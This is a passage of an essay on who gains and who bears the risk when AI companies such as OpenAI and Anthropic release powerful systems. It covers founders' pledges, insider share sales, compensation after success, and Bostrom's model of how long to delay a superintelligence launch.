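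OpenAI had a stronger rule when it created a profit-making arm in 2019. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ordinary shares instead. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or about 0.02% of the value of its holdings at the end of that year. That share is a poor guide to its future giving, because the Foundation had held the new shares for only two months by then and can't easily sell them. It has also announced an initial commitment of $25 billion.

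The company still says it wants to share the benefits of AI widely. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、IPO視野にS-1提出* (2026), OpenAI published a plan in June 2026 saying that these benefits should not be concentrated in particular companies, governments or individuals. This stated aim gives nobody a legal claim to a share of the profits.

Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, and the company has put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $70 billion. If the seven co-founders divided all their wealth equally among everyone on earth, each person would get less than $20. The money could do far more good if it went to the poorest people or paid for medical research. But the donors would choose how to spend it, and the people exposed to the danger would have no claim on it.

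Public ownership would give people a firmer claim to the gains. In June 2026, Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake with the Trump administration, on terms that neither had disclosed. If the United States owned a tenth of a company worth $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth about $370 per American and nothing to the fisherman. A stake could also weaken regulation, because a government that profits from a release has less reason to delay it. Taxing all AI companies' profits would create some of the same incentive, but it wouldn't tie the government's income to the success of one company.

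### Can payment after success make up for the risk of failure?

Before the outcome is known, a person who would get nothing in a catastrophe may still have good reason to accept the gamble if the payment after a success is large enough. At the usual American value of $10 million for a life, a 1% chance of death costs a person $100,000. A payment that arrives only 99% of the time would have to be about $101,000 to make up for that. The $25 from the windfall example would compensate for a risk of death of about one in 400,000.

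A permanent income would be worth much more. Under Jones's formula with γ at 2, someone who lives on $20,000 a year could accept a risk of up to 21% in exchange for another $40,000 every year. A longer life could justify an even higher risk. For most outsiders, guaranteed access to new medicine, or an economy rich enough to support everyone, would do much more to restore overlap than an equal share of today's AI companies.

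Poor people may also accept less money for the same risk because they need the money more, though their deaths are no less serious. A developer who paid each person only the minimum they would accept could put the fisherman in as much danger as the directors while paying him a small fraction of what it paid them.

Sharing the gains can make developers more careful too. The insider who would gain $1 billion and lose $100 million should accept a risk of up to 91%. If a binding pledge took nine-tenths of the gain, the limit would fall to 50%. The pledge would still leave the limit far too high, but a tax deduction for voluntary gifts might hardly lower it at all.

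Payment after success works worst for partial catastrophes, because only the survivors are paid. If everyone dies, nobody is paid. Suppose an AI system helps to cause an epidemic that kills the delivery driver, and its developer later makes enormous profits from other uses of AI. The director and the other survivors would receive dividends, but the driver, who took twelve times the director's risk, would receive nothing. A fair scheme would have to pay him before the release, or at least promise his family a much larger payment if he died.

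## Timing: gains that arrive before the danger, and people who cannot wait

Paying people before a release is fairer to those who might not survive it, but it gives them less reason to care how the release turns out, because they keep the money either way. This hardly matters for the delivery driver, who has no say in the decision, but it matters much more for a director, who does.

### When the money comes first

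Suppose a person would gain g from a release and lose l in a catastrophe, and that the probability of catastrophe is p. If the gain comes only after a safe launch, the usual risk threshold applies, and the release is worthwhile for her when

p < g/(g + l).

If the company pays her before the launch and she keeps the money whatever happens, she gets g for certain. The release is then worthwhile when g is greater than pl, that is, when

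p < g/l.

| | Possible gain | Possible loss | Highest risk if the gain depends on success | Highest risk if the gain comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | $10,000 | $1 million | 0.99% | 1% |
| Engineer | $5 million | $50 million | 9% | 10% |
| Insider | $1 billion | $100 million | 91% | Any risk |

Early payment makes almost no difference to the average person, whose gain is tiny compared with her loss. The insider from the earlier example stands to gain 10 times what she could lose (g/l = 10), so if paid early, she would accept even a certain catastrophe. Getting just the first $100 million early would make up for everything she could lose.

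These figures count early money at its full value, which is wrong for someone who may not live to spend it. Suppose the insider would spend her billion evenly over 40 years, and the launch comes two years after the payment. If the launch kills everyone, she will have spent only $50 million. Her limit then rises from 91% to 1,000/(950 + 100), or about 95%, so early payment only slightly increases the risk she would accept.

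Early payment matters more in a disaster that the insider would survive. Suppose an employee owns shares worth $10 million. A successful release would make them worth $12 million, and a serious failure would bankrupt the company. She should oppose the release if the chance of failure is above 2/12, or about 17%. But if her shares rise to $11 million when the company announces the release, and she can sell before anyone knows whether it is safe, she makes $1 million in either case. If the bankrupt company couldn't compensate its victims, they usually couldn't recover anything from her just because she had once owned shares.

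The formula g/l also applies only if she gets the money on condition that the release goes ahead. If she would keep it even after cancelling, it gives her no reason to proceed. A director who has already sold most of his shares has less to gain from the next release and, on Jones's account of wealth and caution, a comfortable life to protect. Cashing out can therefore make insiders either more or less careful.

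### How much insiders have cashed out

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). That August, OpenAI finished buying about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a company valuation of $852 billion (Walter, *OpenAI-Aktie*, 2026). Its employees had also sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in November 2024, when the company was valued at $157 billion.

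Those prices depended largely on what investors expected OpenAI's future systems to earn. So the sellers collected part of the gain from releases that hadn't happened yet, while the remaining shareholders kept the financial risk. Most of the sellers probably had no say in those releases, and some had already left the company.

Employees also have ordinary reasons to sell. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) explains that when a company stays private for a long time, its shares can leave employees with tax bills and too little cash. It also relays a report that Anthropic's staff sold less in early 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion worth of shares investors had wanted to buy. Some may have expected a better price after the company's public listing.

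Insiders took little money out in the listing itself. Existing shareholders sold only 23.65 million of the 980 million shares on offer, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). They sold them for about $2 billion, at $83 a share. Anthropic sold the rest. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) confirms that the company received nothing from the existing shareholders' sales. Even if the seven co-founders had sold all 23.65 million shares, they would have sold less than 2% of their holdings.

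A listing makes later share sales easier. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but had postponed it by October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026), so its staff will have to wait longer. Financial Express expects the company to explore a listing in 2027 at the earliest.

Insiders can collect billions of dollars before anyone knows whether their companies' most powerful systems are safe, but the people with the most influence over Anthropic still hold nearly all their shares. If a disaster destroyed the company, they would lose most of their fortunes.

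Users also gain early. The nurse in Lisbon has already saved many hours with her current model, and a later catastrophe would not undo that. If a new release saved her $1,000 worth of time a year and the catastrophe came ten years later, she would have gained $10,000 by then. An 85-year-old patient might use the same model for the rest of his life and die before the danger arrived. The same delay can therefore be worth much more to one outsider than to another.

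### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's model of waiting for a safer launch uses the same 40 and 1,400 years as his simplest one. If the launch happens after t years, and P(t) is the risk that it kills everyone, the average person can expect to live for

40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − P(t)) × 1,400

more years. The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

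To find the best date, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400), and k the speed at which safety research reduces the risk. A little more waiting makes the launch safer, which is worth kP, and lets people live a little longer beforehand, which is worth m₁. But some people die while they wait and miss a launch that would have succeeded, at a cost of m₀(1 − P). These balance when

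P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105. This gives the earlier result that, with a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to about 19%. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because the risk falls sooner. If it removes 1% a year, launching at once is best in the model, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety.

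The last result depends heavily on the discount rate. When Bostrom discounts later years of life by 3% a year, the best wait at 1% progress rises from zero to 29 years. Slow safety research therefore isn't a reliable argument for launching now. The same discount raises the 9.4-year wait only to 11.3 years.

Bostrom also expects progress to be uneven, with researchers learning most just after they get a working system to study and less once they have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, research reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% for the following five years. The best pause is about 1.3 years for a starting risk of either 20% or 50%, because the rate drops to 5% after that.

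### Five years left or sixty

The launch date that is best for the average person is too late for some people and too early for others. Old and ill people, like people whose lives are going badly, have less to lose if an early launch fails. Bostrom adds that old and ill people also have reason to prefer an earlier launch because they may not survive until a safer one.

Suppose one woman can expect to live 5 more years and another 60, and either would have 1,400 years after a successful launch. The launch risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. By the formula above, the first woman should accept a launch now, because the risk is already below her threshold of about 65%. The second should wait 12.7 years, until the risk has fallen to about 13%.

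| Launch date | Life expectancy of the woman with 5 years left | Life expectancy of the woman with 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 700 years | 700 years |
| In 5 years | 366 years | 912 years |
| In 12.7 years | 100 years | 996 years |

An immediate launch would expose both women to the same danger and offer them the same reward. They disagree about when to launch because the first has only about an 8% chance of living another 12.7 years, while the second has about an 81% chance. Making the AI company's directors share the danger wouldn't settle this. A director with 60 years left who cared only about his own survival would wait longer than the first woman wanted. If he launched immediately to beat a rival, he would serve her interests better than his own.

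The example assumes that the new treatments arrive as soon as the launch succeeds. If they took three years, the first woman would have only about a 55% chance of living to receive them. She should still prefer an immediate launch, because any further delay would reduce that chance.

### Grandchildren and grandparents

Bostrom cautions that old people don't care only about themselves. Suppose the two women are grandmother and granddaughter. If the grandmother values each year of her granddaughter's life as much as a year of her own, she should still narrowly prefer an immediate launch. If she values her granddaughter's years twice as much, she should prefer to wait about four years.

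Granddaughters care about their grandmothers too, so they might accept an earlier launch than they would choose for themselves. Bostrom thinks the two effects might roughly cancel out, but he offers no measurements. Many parents would refuse a risk to their child that they would take themselves, so the effects may not be equally strong.

Someone who wants to give priority to the worst off also has to decide whether the old or the young are worse off. An old person has fewer years left, but a young person who dies has had fewer years in total. Bostrom rejects the idea that people who have already lived longer should have a weaker claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. It seems implausible that the child has the stronger claim just because he is younger now, since both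 would otherwise die at the same age.

On another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. This view would favour a much later launch, because an early one could deprive young people of years that the old have already had. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which the new medicine might remove. That is a good reason to think an 80-year-old could gain a great deal from the launch, but a 20-year-old could still object to risking the ordinary lifespan that the 80-year-old has already had.

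Better medicine would reduce the conflict by making it safer for everyone to wait. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. He would also welcome progress in cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that later doctors can revive them. But very few people use cryonics and nobody knows whether it works, so someone with five years left to live can't yet rely on it.

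### Would people always choose to wait?

The LessWrong reader who compared the two deals also suspected that following the timing model might mean delaying forever. Suppose the best wait calculated today is three years. A year later, births have roughly replaced deaths, and the average person alive still has 40 years left. If the best wait is still three years then, and every year after that, the launch never happens.

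This doesn't follow in the simple model if safety improves as expected. The calculation a year later starts from a lower risk, so it gives a shorter wait. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the answers are:

| Years since the first calculation | Risk of a launch | Best further wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.4 years |
| 1 | 45% | 8.4 years |
| 5 | 30% | 4.4 years |
| 9 | 19.4% | 4 months |
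| 10 | 17.4% | None |

Each calculation gives the same launch date, even though the people alive have changed. The stopping point of about 19% depends on death rates and the speed of research, which have not changed.

People could keep postponing the launch forever if they kept expecting safety progress that never arrived. If the risk stayed at 50% but everyone still expected it to fall by 10% a year, the best choice would always seem to be waiting another 9.4 years. After 20 years, about 39% of the people alive at the start would have died, and launching would be no safer. If people accepted that safety wasn't improving, their best choice under the simple model would be to launch at once, at a 50% risk. With later years discounted by 3%, it would be never to launch.

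The worry is also partly right about one of Bostrom's more complicated models, which discounts later years, makes life after a success twice as good, and assumes that people dislike gambling with their lives. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait in that model is 8.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 20.6%. But if the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is still 1.1 years, so anyone who repeated the calculation on the planned launch date would postpone the launch by about another year.

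This happens because the first calculation includes the 8.4 years people will enjoy while they wait, which they will have had even if the launch fails. A new calculation on the launch date excludes those years because they have already passed, so a failure leaves people with nothing and looks worse. The postponements eventually end, because the best choice in this model is to launch at once when the starting risk is 5%, and research that removes 10% of the risk each year would lower it to that level after about 22 years.

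People can also postpone a launch indefinitely without any calculation. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He adds that the people in charge might always be healthy and far from old age, with each new group finding its own reasons to wait. In the simple model, a new group with the same life expectancy and the same estimate of the risk would keep the old launch date, so it would need some other reason to delay, such as greater caution or fear of blame.

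Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. Such a body could commit in advance to allowing a launch once the risk, as measured by independent tests, fell below a fixed level. This would make it harder for later officials to keep postponing the launch. If the level were 13%, though, the woman with five years left would probably die before the launch.
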